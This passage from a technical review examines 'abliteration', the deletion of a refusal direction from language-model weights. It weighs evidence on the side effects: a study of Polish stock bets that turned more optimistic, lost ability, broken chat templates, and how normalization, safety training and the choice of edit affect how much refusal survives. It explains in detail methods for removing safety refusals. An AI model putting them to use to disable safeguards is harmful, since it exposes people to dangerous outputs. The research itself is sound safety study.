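| Bets on a rising price (pp) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence (scale from 0 to 1) | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the self-criticism (words) | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words of self-criticism | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

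The edited Gemma bet that a stock would rise about 660 more times than the original did, and the edited Qwen about 400 more times. Stocks in the same week share much of their news, so Fafuła treated the 18 weeks, rather than all 5,400 bets, as independent. This roughly doubles Gemma's standard error, but the evidence is still strong. In each pair, the edited model was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks, which would happen by chance about once in 1,500 tries.

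The Warsaw market's rise during the test can't explain the gap, because both models in a pair read the same material. The gap also persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 percentage points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered the prediction that the edited models would be more optimistic. A second registered prediction, that they would make fewer decisions with very low confidence, failed because none of the four models made more than a handful of such decisions. Fafuła drew up the list of doubt words only after the run, so the vocabulary results are exploratory.

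After editing, the two models' stated confidence changed in opposite directions. Fafuła considers this the most surprising result and, because the same publisher edited both models, attributes it to differences between the originals. But the publisher's exact procedure isn't public, and the two edits may have differed in strength or in the layers they changed.

Stated confidence is also a poor guide to how consistently a model decides. After the edit, the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, but its decisions were about as consistent as before. Each of the four models made the same bet in all five repeats in 91 to 95% of cases.

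The edited Gemma was no better than the original at predicting the market, but it bet more on a rise during a test in which the market mostly rose. An ordinary performance score could therefore have made the edit look like an improvement. On the 20 largest stocks, the edited model's bets earned an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell, while the original's earned almost nothing in either. The test had 12 rising weeks and 6 falling weeks, so the edited model's bets gained about 0.18% a week on average. With 6 rising weeks and 12 falling weeks, the same bets would have lost about 0.22% a week.

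### Damage or a different inclination?

A damaged model might also bet differently because it no longer follows its instructions properly. Fafuła checked this by testing whether each response had the required format, listed two to four risks and named a specific event that would reverse the decision. Qwen scored 100% on all three both before and after the edit, so weaker instruction following can't explain the changes in its bets, confidence and vocabulary. Gemma did slightly worse after the edit, naming a specific price or level as the reversal point in 85% of responses, down from 95%.

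These checks don't rule out subtler damage. They are so easy that Qwen scored full marks on them, and a model can fill in a form correctly while weighing the evidence badly. Fafuła argues that damage would produce noise rather than a consistent shift. The answers were stable across repeats, which makes random errors an unlikely cause, but a model that had become worse at weighing evidence could still err consistently in one direction.

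The study also has no random-direction control, so it doesn't show whether the optimism comes from removing refusal specifically or just from editing the weights. Fafuła, an independent researcher whose paper is still a draft, used only one task, in Polish, with the model in one role. The result establishes that these two edited models behave differently from their originals on this task, but not how they would judge a medical or legal case.

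If removing refusal does cause the effect, the reason may be that the refusal direction partly represents danger, which Arditi and colleagues consider possible. Without that direction, the model might give less weight to the risks in an analyst's brief. Abliteration may also make cautious wording less likely, which would fit the loss of doubt words and could explain the lower scores on TruthfulQA. The rise in words such as "although" fits this explanation less well, because those words also qualify a statement. Fafuła suggests that the models may have become more positive or agreeable in general, which a similar test outside finance could show.

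### Faults in downloaded models

Two technical faults produced misleading results in earlier stages of Fafuła's work. Fafuła discarded those runs, so the faults do not affect the figures above.

One fault involved quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. In a pilot, Fafuła compared an original model with an edited one, each compressed to 4 bits by a different program. The edit seemed to have eliminated low-confidence decisions. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed models, the edited Gemma made more low-confidence decisions than its original. The pilot's bets were also less stable. Five repeats disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the main study. Fafuła blames this on the compression and the pilot's more complex prompt. The pilot differed from the main study in several ways, so we can't tell how much of its false result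 came from compression alone.

The other fault was in the edited Gemma's chat template, which was older than the original's and mishandled the format of the messages Fafuła's software sent, so the edited model received its instructions inside brackets and quotation marks, with codes in place of line breaks. Fafuła discarded the whole run, repeated it with the original's template and checked that both models then received exactly the same tokens. The edited Qwen also came with a different template from the original's, but the two templates produced the same text in all 1,080 combinations of stock and week.

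A difference between two downloaded models may come from how their files were prepared rather than from the removal of refusal. Young's saved copies of Gemma 2 27B, for example, had lost a configuration setting. A fair comparison uses the same precision and template for both models and, if they are compressed, the same compression program. Testers should also compare the text that reaches each model, because a faulty template causes no error message and the answers can look normal.

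Fafuła concludes that such faults are typical in studies of published edits. Two cases in one project are too few to show that, but they cast doubt on any comparison that didn't check for such faults. For someone who downloads and runs the edited Gemma, the faulty template may contribute to the model's behaviour. Replacing the template fixes the fault, which is much easier than fixing a change in the weights.

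### The early check on personality

Arditi and colleagues were more reassuring in their 2024 study, reporting that preliminary experiments suggested no change in the model's "chat personality" or in its behaviour outside refusal.

The researchers based this on a small check of one model, Llama 3 8B. They read its answers to a random sample of harmless requests, before and after the edit, and printed three pairs. These requests were for a summary of a successful small business, a list of foods native to Mexico and an explanation of two kinds of software. The printed parts of the two food lists are identical, and the other pairs differ only in details. The researchers say the paired answers were often exactly the same, but they didn't score them or count the matches.

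Such a check could not have found a shift like the one in Fafuła's experiment. The printed requests are for facts, which leave little room for an optimistic or cautious answer. A few examples are also not enough. A researcher would need about 260 independent decisions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point shift in a yes-or-no judgement. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and an edited model can seem unchanged in conversation while its decisions differ on average.

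A test in the same appendix suggests that the edit changed something besides refusal. The researchers asked the original and edited models which of five requests they should accept. Both made the same choices and said they would reject a request for petrol bomb instructions, although the edited model had lost nearly all its refusals. The original cited the danger and the law, while the edited model said the request was a factual question and not a request for a creative response. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the edited model may have trouble understanding its new behaviour.

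Nguyen and colleagues found that some edited models judged their own earlier answers differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies whether models can detect changes to their own activations, reports that this ability and refusal are in tension in many current models. An edited model's account of what it will or won't do is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour.

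### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. In the 2026 study, Young tested for this with 350 harmless prompts, 250 of them from XSTest, a set written to provoke such refusals. These refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was an edit of Gemma 4 31B that also failed to reduce refusals of harmful requests.

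The result is convincing because Young compared each edited model with its original prompt by prompt and corrected for the number of models tested. But a statistically significant fall in refusals can be small. If an edited model answered 12 prompts that its original had refused, and refused no new ones, the fall would be only 3.4 percentage points but still significant after the correction.

How much users gain depends on how often they meet such refusals. Suppose the original model refuses 2% of someone's everyday requests and answers 90% of the rest well, so 88.2% of all requests get a good answer. If the edited model refuses none but answers only 88% well, that person is no better off. Someone whose work often involves drugs, weapons or computer security may meet many more refusals and gain far more from the edit.

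The count also depends on an automatic judge, which decides whether each response is a refusal. Young cites research in which the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nobody has checked the judge against human labels on responses from edited models. Young compared the judge with a simpler method that searches for typical refusal phrases, using responses to harmful requests. Agreement between the two methods fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.39 on the edited ones. One reason is that edited models can keep using cautious wording after they stop refusing. They often answer a request and add a warning late in the response, which the phrase search counts as a refusal.

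### Compliance and competence

A model complies if it attempts what the user asked, even if it does so badly. Removing refusal directly changes only compliance. If the original model lacked the knowledge to complete a task, the edited model will also lack it, and may give a confident wrong answer where the original would have declined.

Young cites an experiment on security tasks in which removing a single direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. In Young's own data on the 32 larger edited models, a second automatic judge rated 75% of non-refusals harmful. The rest may have been evasive, incomplete or harmless, or the judge may have misclassified them. A response rated harmful may still be inaccurate, because a judge can detect dangerous content without establishing whether the instructions would work.

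Conversely, a model can appear safe only because it can't operate its tools properly. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) counted how often models that can operate software tools took unsafe actions. Ablation left one Gemma model producing degenerate output, and the paper attributes that model's result to a collapse in ability, not a gain in safety.

Measuring competence on harmful requests is difficult because few people can judge the answers, and testing them could be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoid this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. They then overcome the refusals and mark the answers. The loss is the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy:

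loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The loss is the relative drop from a model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the topic to its accuracy on the questions it answers once the refusals have been overcome. If a model solved 80% of the problems before and gets 60% of its answers right afterwards, the loss is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues found that overcoming refusal often reduced accuracy, and that the loss varied widely between methods with similar success at getting an answer. They tested methods such as rewritten prompts and fine-tuning, not directional ablation, so their figures don't apply to abliterated models.

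The same design would work for abliteration. A researcher could train a model to refuse arithmetic, remove the refusal by ablation and compare its answers with those it gave before the training. This would measure competence on questions the model refused before the edit, whereas ordinary benchmarks consist almost entirely of questions the original model was willing to answer.

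## What makes some models easier to damage than others?

No single property of a model predicts how much ability it loses. Some useful features point partly along the deleted direction, so deleting it weakens them too. This overlap is the best-supported cause of the loss. Model size explains little. Safety training and architecture affect how much refusal survives an edit, but surviving refusal and lost ability can each occur without the other. The choice of edit also matters. Yi 1.5 9B lost 18.8 percentage points on GSM8K after one edit and almost nothing after two others.

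### Overlap with the deleted direction

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, for example that a passage is Python code or that a number is negative. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. Let f be such a direction, with length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between f and the refusal direction r. Ablation changes f to

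f′ = f − c r

A later layer reads the feature by measuring how far the activation extends along f. Ablation reduces this value from 1 to 1 − c², removing a fraction c² of the signal. In the earlier three-number example, r was (0.6, 0.8, 0). A feature along (1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with r, and ablation turns it into (0.64, −0.48, 0). A layer that reads the first number now gets 0.64 instead of 1, a loss of 36%.

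| Cosine with r | Share of the signal removed | Most features that can overlap this much, if all are perpendicular to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 (typical of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions) | 0.024% | 4,096 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 2 |

The last column follows from Pythagoras's theorem, which implies that the shares for perpendicular features can't add up to more than 1. Deleting one direction can therefore badly damage two features or slightly weaken a hundred, but it can't badly damage all hundred. Real models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so their features can't all be perpendicular and the limit is only a rough guide.

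For a random direction, the expected share is one divided by the number of dimensions, or 1/4096 in the table. This is why removing a random direction hardly changed MMLU scores when Nguyen and colleagues tried it. A cosine of 0.1 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion features. An overlap large enough to matter must therefore come from training, for example if the model uses the same direction to detect danger in a medical question and to control whether it refuses.

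This account leaves out some of what later layers do. They may respond only to signals above a threshold, so a 9% loss could switch a response off or make no difference. Losses can also build up across layers, so that if 20 layers in turn read a feature and recompute it, losing 1% each time, 18% of the signal disappears. But only the first ablation removes anything if the stream just carries the signal forward.

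Ablation can also disturb features that weren't active. In the example, the second number went from 0 to −0.48, so a layer that uses that number for something else would detect a feature that isn't in the text. Finally, later layers may rebuild a lost signal from other information.

### How separable are refusal and ability?

There is only indirect evidence that the refusal direction overlaps with directions the model needs for other tasks, such as arithmetic, because neither Young nor Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the cosine between them. Wei, Huang and colleagues came close to testing for overlap in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They examined how far refusal and general ability depend on the same weights in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and 13B.

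They scored every weight w for its importance to a set of answers:

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

The product estimates how much L, the model's loss on the answers, would change if w were set to zero. The researchers calculated one score from refusals of harmful requests and another from answers to ordinary instructions. They then deleted weights that ranked high for refusal, in some tests sparing those that also ranked high for ordinary answers.

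They did the same with ranks. A rank is one output direction of a matrix, together with everything the matrix writes along it. Deleting a rank is the same operation as weight orthogonalization, except that each matrix has its own direction. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B on six multiple-choice tests after some of these deletions.

| What the researchers deleted | Accuracy (%) |
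|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 |
| The weights most important for refusal | about 35 |
| The one rank most important for refusal | 38 |
| Six ranks important for refusal, without the part they share with the 96 ranks most important for ordinary answers | 58 |

Guessing would average 37.5%, because three of the tests have two options per question and three have four. Deleting a single rank therefore destroyed all the ability these tests could detect. After the researchers removed the shared part, deleting six ranks did no measurable harm, and the model complied with 71% of harmful requests under ordinary use. The overlap explanation predicts this contrast.

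The contrast probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary abliteration. The researchers found the most important rank from the model's refusals alone, without subtracting anything for harmless text, so that rank probably includes much of what the model needs to write any sentence. Difference-in-means subtracts the average for harmless text, so its direction includes much less of this.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the parts critical to safety are sparse, making up about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the ranks. But their standard for preserved ability was lenient. They looked for deletions that kept accuracy above 50%, and a fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing. They tested only multiple-choice questions and only one family of models, from 2023.

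The overlap was smaller in MLP layers than in attention layers. This suggests that a model whose refusals depend mainly on its MLP layers should be easier to edit without damage, but nobody has tested this by comparing abliterated models.

Refusal also seems separable from ability in newer models, at least in practice. In Young's 2026 study, the two published edits that cut refusals to only about 1% of harmful requests, with almost no loss of ability, were of Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen3.8 27B. In these two models, either refusal overlaps little with the tested abilities, or a careful edit can remove it without destroying what they share.

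Within one model, refusal may be easier to separate from some subjects than from others. FitzGerald and colleagues tested their military model on specialist tasks as well as public benchmarks. In a version that still refused 49% of the prompts used to tune the edit, the score was essentially unchanged on a test for combat medics but fell by 16.2% on a test named after the C-130, a military transport aircraft. The overlap explanation allows for this, because the deleted direction can overlap with the features the model uses for one subject but not with those it uses for another.

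But it doesn't explain why performance should drop more on aircraft than on battlefield medicine, which seems closer to the topics that models refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that such changes can't be interpreted because the tasks are too different from the prompts used for the edit. They also tested many versions on many tasks, so the largest drop may be partly due to chance.

### Model size

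A larger model has a wider residual stream, so one direction is a smaller part of it. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and Llama 3 70B has 8,192, which reduces the expected share lost by chance from 0.024% to 0.012%. Both shares are negligible, so accidental overlap is harmless at either size. A wider stream does not protect a model against overlap that training has created.

The MMLU losses that Arditi and colleagues measured were almost unrelated to model size. These results don't support the idea that larger models are damaged less because their extra space keeps learned features further apart.

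Comparisons between model families make it hard to isolate the effect of size, because training and architecture also differ. Young's 2026 study largely avoids this problem for two models from the same family and release, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model still refused after four kinds of edit.

| Edit | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
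| None | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| Difference-in-means direction | 20.6 | 47.4 |
| Same, after taking out the harmless average's direction and restoring the size of the weights | 13.8 | 3.9 |
| Several directions | 12.2 | 42.7 |
| Arbitrary-rank ablation | 4.7 | 6.1 |

The larger model kept far more refusal after two of the edits, less after a third and about the same after the fourth. Repeating a search can change these figures by 10 percentage points or more, so only the two large gaps are likely to be real. Neither model lost more than 8 points on any of the five ability tests. Size may therefore affect how well a particular method removes refusal, but the comparison gives no sign that it determines how much ability the model loses.

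### Safety training

Developers teach refusal in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that resemble those people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The choice of method could affect where in the model refusal is represented or how closely it is tied to other behaviour.

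Young (2025) suggested that models trained only with DPO are easier to edit. The evidence comes from one model, Zephyr 7B, which refused 2 of 100 harmful requests after the automated search, the fewest of eight models.

| Model | Training after the base model | Refusals left (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DPO only | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised, DPO | 16 |
| StableLM 2 12B | Supervised, DPO | 54 |
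| DeepSeek 7B | Supervised, RLHF | 16 |
| Qwen3 8B | Supervised, RLHF | 25 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | Supervised, RLHF | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised, RLHF | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised, RLHF, DPO | 24 |

Models with the same broad recipe differ by up to 38 refusals, so the recipe's name is of little use for prediction. Zephyr may also have refused few requests to begin with. Its developers removed the built-in safety alignment from its training data and warned that the model was likely to produce problematic text.

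The 2025 results are even less informative about ability. Young had no benchmark scores for the original Zephyr, so it is unknown how much ability the model lost. The table lists the same recipe for DeepSeek 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, but Yi lost four times as many points on GSM8K.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change a model's safety training and then attack the model. They show that safety training can make refusal much harder to remove. According to Young's 2026 review of the literature, refusals fell by at most 10% after abliteration in models trained to give longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens, compared with 70 to 80% in models without this training. In another experiment, training Llama 3 8B to keep refusing while its refusal direction was removed cut the success rate of that attack from 53% to 10%.

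Such training might also make a model easier to damage, though indirectly, if people respond to the remaining refusals with a stronger edit. Removing one direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with a useful feature takes away 1% of the feature's signal, while removing ten such directions, all perpendicular to each other, takes away 10%. But one better-chosen direction may work as well as ten poor ones, so a stronger edit isn't always necessary.

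One reasoning model may show this kind of damage. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted how often four models failed to finish their chain of thought on harmful requests, before and after ablation. They took the directions to ablate from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought.

| Model | Unfinished before ablation (%) | After removing the end-of-prompt direction (%) | After removing the chain-of-thought direction (%) |
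|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4 | 39.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Some of the unfinished answers from gpt-oss-20b were endless loops or gibberish. It is the only one of the four models trained to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought, so removing the direction may disturb how it moves from considering a request to answering it. But gpt-oss-20b is also the largest of the four, and the only one that sends each token through only some of its MLP networks. Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that their comparison can't separate the effects of size and training. The damage also depended heavily on which direction was removed. Removing the other one left only 4.1% of the answers unfinished.

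### Normalization after the edited matrix

A model's architecture can affect damage by changing what an edit does. Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. They divide the output by its overall size, then multiply each coordinate by a fixed number, called a gain, learned in training. This normalisation lets part of the deleted direction return.

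Write o for the output of the edited matrix and γ for the gains. The amount that reaches the stream along the refusal direction is

Σ rᵢ γᵢ oᵢ / size(o)

where the sum runs over all coordinates i. Weight orthogonalization makes Σ rᵢ oᵢ zero, which is not the same thing unless the gains are equal. In the earlier toy example, where one gain was 2 and the others were 1, the 0.19 units that got through were about 5% of what the unedited layer would have added along r, leaving out the division by size. The more uneven the gains are, the more of the deleted direction can return.

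In the 2026 study, Young corrected one of the edits for this effect by accounting for the gains, so that the component along r is zero after normalization rather than before. Young then compared the corrected and uncorrected edits on all four models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused after the uncorrected edit (%) | After the corrected edit (%) | Change in ability after the corrected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
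| Gemma 2 27B | 45.2 | 41.0 | No test changed by more than 8 pp |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.4 | 20.5 | −21.4 pp on average |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.6 | 0.5 | −8.1 pp on average |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 65.0 | 57.5 | No test changed by more than 8 pp |

Refusal fell in all four models after the correction, which is good evidence that the uncorrected edits had left part of the refusal direction in place. No model lost more than 4.2 points on average after the uncorrected edits. The correction came with a much larger loss in Gemma 4 31B and a somewhat larger one in OLMo 2 32B.

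The losses were concentrated in programming. Gemma 4 31B lost 53.0 points on HumanEval and 33.6 on MBPP, compared with 9.7 on MMLU-Pro, 10.4 on instruction following and only about 0.3 on the mathematics test GSM8K, inferred from its average. OLMo 2 32B lost 13.4 points on HumanEval and 19.2 on MBPP, and an average of about 2.6 on the other three tests. These results fit an overlap between what the edit removed and features needed for writing code better than they fit uniform damage, which should have hurt mathematics too. Young didn't look for such an overlap.

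The correction could also have caused damage. Many gains are close to zero, so an edit has to change the matrix's output a lot in those coordinates to cancel a component there. Because the model then divides the whole output by its size, a large change in a few coordinates can weaken all the others. Young limited such changes, but their effect on ability is unknown.

These results don't show that normalization makes a model fragile. Gemma 2 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B have the same kind of normalization, and neither had a large loss after the corrected edit. Each corrected edit also came from its own automated search, which may have chosen different layers and strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. Each model also had only one search.

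Gemma 4 31B can also lose its refusals without losing much ability. After arbitrary-rank ablation, it refused 0.6% of harmful requests, far fewer than after the corrected edit, and its average score fell by at most 4.2 points. The damage therefore came from a particular way of editing this model.

Young corrected only one of the methods, so the other direction-based edits still don't fully remove the direction from Gemma and OLMo models. This may partly explain why those edits left the models' abilities mostly intact.

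### Compensation by later layers

Later layers may also make up for what an edit removes. Young cites ablation studies in which researchers disabled one component of a model and later components compensated for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair could protect ability by restoring useful signals, but it could also preserve refusal by restoring the signal the edit was meant to remove.

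If an edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream, no later layer can write along the refusal direction r, so any compensation has to use other directions. Young's edits covered only some layers and left the embeddings unchanged, so an unedited layer could detect a harmful request from other clues and write the deleted component back.

Self-repair is hard to distinguish from incomplete removal due to normalization by behavior alone, because the model keeps refusing in both cases. The corrected edit helps to tell them apart. It lowered refusal in Olmo 3.1 32B only from 65.0% to 57.5%, so the normalization gains probably explain little of that model's resistance. The rest could come from self-repair, from refusal that depends on several directions, or from a search that chose a poor edit.

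Young did not measure self-repair in any of the models. A researcher could measure it by running the same harmful and harmless prompts before and after the edit and recording what each later layer adds to the residual stream. If self-repair protects ability, the compensating changes on harmless prompts should be largest in the models that lose the least ability.

### Resistance and damage

An edit to remove refusal can fail because the model still refuses or because it loses an ability, such as writing code. These failures are easy to confuse, but Young's 2026 results include clear cases of each without the other.

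| Model | Edit | Harmful requests still refused (%) | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | One direction, uncorrected | 65.0 | No test changed by more than 8 pp |
| OLMo 2 32B | One direction, corrected | 0.5 | −8.1 pp on average |
| Gemma 4 31B | One direction, corrected | 20.5 | −21.4 pp on average |
| Gemma 4 31B | Several directions | 67.8 | −8.4 pp on MBPP |
| Gemma 4 31B | Arbitrary-rank ablation | 0.6 | No worse than −4.2 pp on average |

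Olmo 3.1 32B resisted removal without a large loss of ability, while OLMo 2 32B lost nearly all its refusals and a good deal of its programming ability. Gemma 4 31B appears resistant, fragile or neither, depending on the edit. It was extremely resistant to the plain difference-in-means edit. Every version in the search with a first-token KL divergence below 3 (thirty times Young's limit) still refused at least 98 of the 100 tuning prompts.

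A model's resistance to one method is weak evidence of how it will respond to others. Olmo 3.1 32B kept most of its refusals after Young's single-direction edits, but a published edit of the same model refused only 0.7% of harmful requests and lost hardly any ability.

Testing whether one model is easier to damage than another requires removing the same share of refusals from both by the same method, then comparing their abilities. Young instead chose the edit that left the fewest refusals within a fixed limit on first-token divergence. The edited models refused anywhere from 0.6% to 90% of harmful requests, so their losses of ability are not directly comparable.

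## How much of the damage comes from the way the edit is made?

In the best comparison so far, a better choice of direction avoided nearly half of the loss on TruthfulQA and overcame refusals about as well. Other refinements may also help, but few tests have changed only one feature of the edit. It is therefore still unclear why, in Young's 2025 comparison, Yi 1.5 9B lost 18.8 percentage points on GSM8K after one edit and almost nothing after two others.

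### Deleting a component or resetting it

Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, but zero may not be a normal value for the model. Suppose this component averages 5 units on harmless prompts and 12 on harmful ones. Ablation shifts the harmless average by 5 units, even though harmless prompts didn't need to change. Setting the component to 5 for every prompt would instead shift the harmful average by 7 units and leave the harmless average unchanged.

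Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, call this affine concept editing. With m for the average activation on harmless prompts, their edit is

x′ = x − r rᵀx + r rᵀm

The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and the last one adds back the average for harmless prompts. Individual harmless prompts still shift, because they vary around that average. If the average is 5 units and the standard deviation is 2, the mean squared shift is 2² = 4 when the component is reset to the average, compared with 5² + 2² = 29 when it is set to zero.

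Zeroing and resetting erase the same information, because each gives every activation the same component along r, whatever it was before. If resetting prevents damage that zeroing causes, that damage came from moving activations to unusual values rather than from the loss of information.

Marshall and colleagues found such a case among the ten models they tested. It was a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that reads text by updating a running state instead of looking back over earlier tokens. After ordinary ablation, the model answered a harmful request with a jumble of digits, symbols and word fragments, but it answered in coherent sentences after the affine edit. They inspected its activations and concluded that zeroing was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2.

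The result doesn't show that resetting preserves ability in ordinary chat models, because Marshall and colleagues scored refusals but ran no ability benchmarks, and the collapse occurred in only one model, which had an unusual design. Zeroing did little damage in the 13 transformers Arditi and colleagues tested, perhaps because their check on harmless prompts tended to exclude directions with a large average on those prompts.

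Resetting can also do more harm than zeroing. Marshall and colleagues measured the harmless average at the last token of the prompt but applied the edit at every token. If tokens in the middle of an answer normally extend 1 unit along the direction, resetting them to an average of 5 moves them by 4 units, while zeroing moves them by 1. In image recognition, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) similarly reports that setting parts of a network to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. Units in such networks are often inactive, so zero may be a common value for them, and the better choice probably depends on the model.

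### What else the direction carries

A direction estimated from harmful and harmless prompts reflects every difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts mention computers or contain blunt orders more often, the direction may partly represent those features, and deleting it would weaken them too. Removing those features from the direction before the edit should then reduce the damage.

The simplest proposal is to leave the harmless average unchanged. *Projected Abliteration* (2025), an article by a practitioner, recommends deleting only the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to that average. In the earlier three-number example, the harmful average was (5, 5, 3) and the harmless one was (2, 1, 3). Deleting the full direction moved the harmless average to (0.8, −0.6, 3). Deleting only the perpendicular part leaves it at (2, 1, 3) and moves the harmful average to (3.43,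 1.71, 5.14), which is the harmless average multiplied by 1.71. Most models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, so later layers would receive nearly the same input for both averages.

The evidence for this proposal is thin. The article describes one edited model, Gemma 3 12B, which answered harmful test prompts, often with disclaimers. It does not report ability scores from before and after the edit, or compare the edit with one that differed only in the projection. In a comment below the article, the developer of an automated tool says that a similar change led to slightly worse scores on a measure combining refusals and KL divergence.

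The same article contains a clearer example of damage from a bad estimate. In Gemma 3 12B, a few extremely large values dominated the average activations, and ordinary abliteration left the model unable to write grammatical text. When the practitioner limited those values before taking the averages, the model could lose its refusals and still write grammatically, so the broken grammar came from the distorted estimate. Another 12-billion-parameter model with a different design didn't need this correction.

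Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, went further and tried to remove many unwanted features from the refusal direction. He estimated separate directions for abilities such as logic, mathematics and coding, and for features of style. He then used regression to find the part of the refusal direction that these directions could predict, and subtracted it. The table compares the raw and cleaned directions in five models. Cristofano reports perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and the table converts it back to loss in nats.

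| Model | Harmful requests refused, raw / cleaned (%) | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text, raw / cleaned (nats per token) | First-token KL divergence, raw / cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0 / 0 | 0.195 / 0.004 | 0.622 / 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0 / 0 | 0.065 / −0.004 | 2.088 / 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42 / 2 | 0.110 / 0.001 | 1.337 / 0.016 |
| Ministral 3B | 0 / 2 | 0.002 / 0.003 | 0.097 / 0.018 |
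| Ministral 14B | 12 / 0 | 0.068 / 0.003 | 0.723 / 0.026 |

The cleaned edit kept all five models closer to their originals than the raw edit did by first-token divergence, and four of the five by loss. This difference did not come from leaving more refusals in place. In the two models where the raw edit left many refusals, the cleaned edit left fewer and still changed the model less.

However, the raw edit was a weak baseline. It raised the loss by an average of 0.088 nats, whereas ablation in Arditi and colleagues' models raised the loss on general text by an average of only 0.004 nats. Cristofano calculated KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction, so his values aren't strictly comparable with those of other studies, but four of the five raw edits would probably have failed the 2024 check on harmless prompts. A carefully chosen raw direction might have done nearly as well as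 the cleaned one.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cleaning. Cristofano's method repeats the edit in several rounds, using the requests the model still refuses, and sets the edit's strength in its own way. In one layer of Qwen3-VL 2B, his concept directions together explained only about 3.5% of the variance in the refusal direction. Subtracting a part that small turns the direction by about 11 degrees, so the raw and cleaned directions were almost the same.

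A small correction can still matter if it removes an overlap with a large vector. Suppose the average harmless activation is 100 units long and has a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal direction. That overlap accounts for only 1% of the direction's squared length, but deleting the direction shifts the harmless average by 10 units. This could explain Cristofano's results, but so could a better choice of strength. Running the same procedure with and without the subtraction would distinguish between the two explanations.

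His tests of mathematics and code are less informative. He measured how well the cleaned models predicted the text of 1,000 problems each from GSM8K and MBPP, and found almost no increase in loss. He gives no such scores for the raw edit, so we can't tell from these tests whether cleaning helped. The scores also don't show whether the models could still solve the problems.

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that estimating the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject can leave nearly all refusals in place. Matching the prompts this way, for example pairing an attack on a network with its defence, is meant to keep topics out of the direction. Petrov tested it on Qwen3.5 2B with nine categories of harmful request. The original model refused all ten test prompts. Directions from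 the matched prompts removed at most one refusal at any layer, while directions estimated against general harmless prompts removed all ten at six different layers.

According to Petrov, the difference between matched prompts was too small for deleting it to affect the model, about a tenth as large as the difference between unmatched ones. But the usual edit scales the direction to length one, so the size of the original difference doesn't determine the edit's strength. A small difference could still be harder to estimate. If random error adds 2 units at right angles to a true difference of 10 units, the estimate has a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction. With the same error and a true difference of 1 unit, the cosine is 0.45.

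One of Petrov's checks suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. He compared the estimated directions with the differences between prompts that the model refused and prompts on the same topic that it answered. On average, the matched directions captured 60% of those differences and the unmatched ones 69%, a modest gap for such different results. Another possibility is that harmless questions about dangerous subjects already activate the refusal direction to some extent, so subtracting them removes part of the refusal signal.

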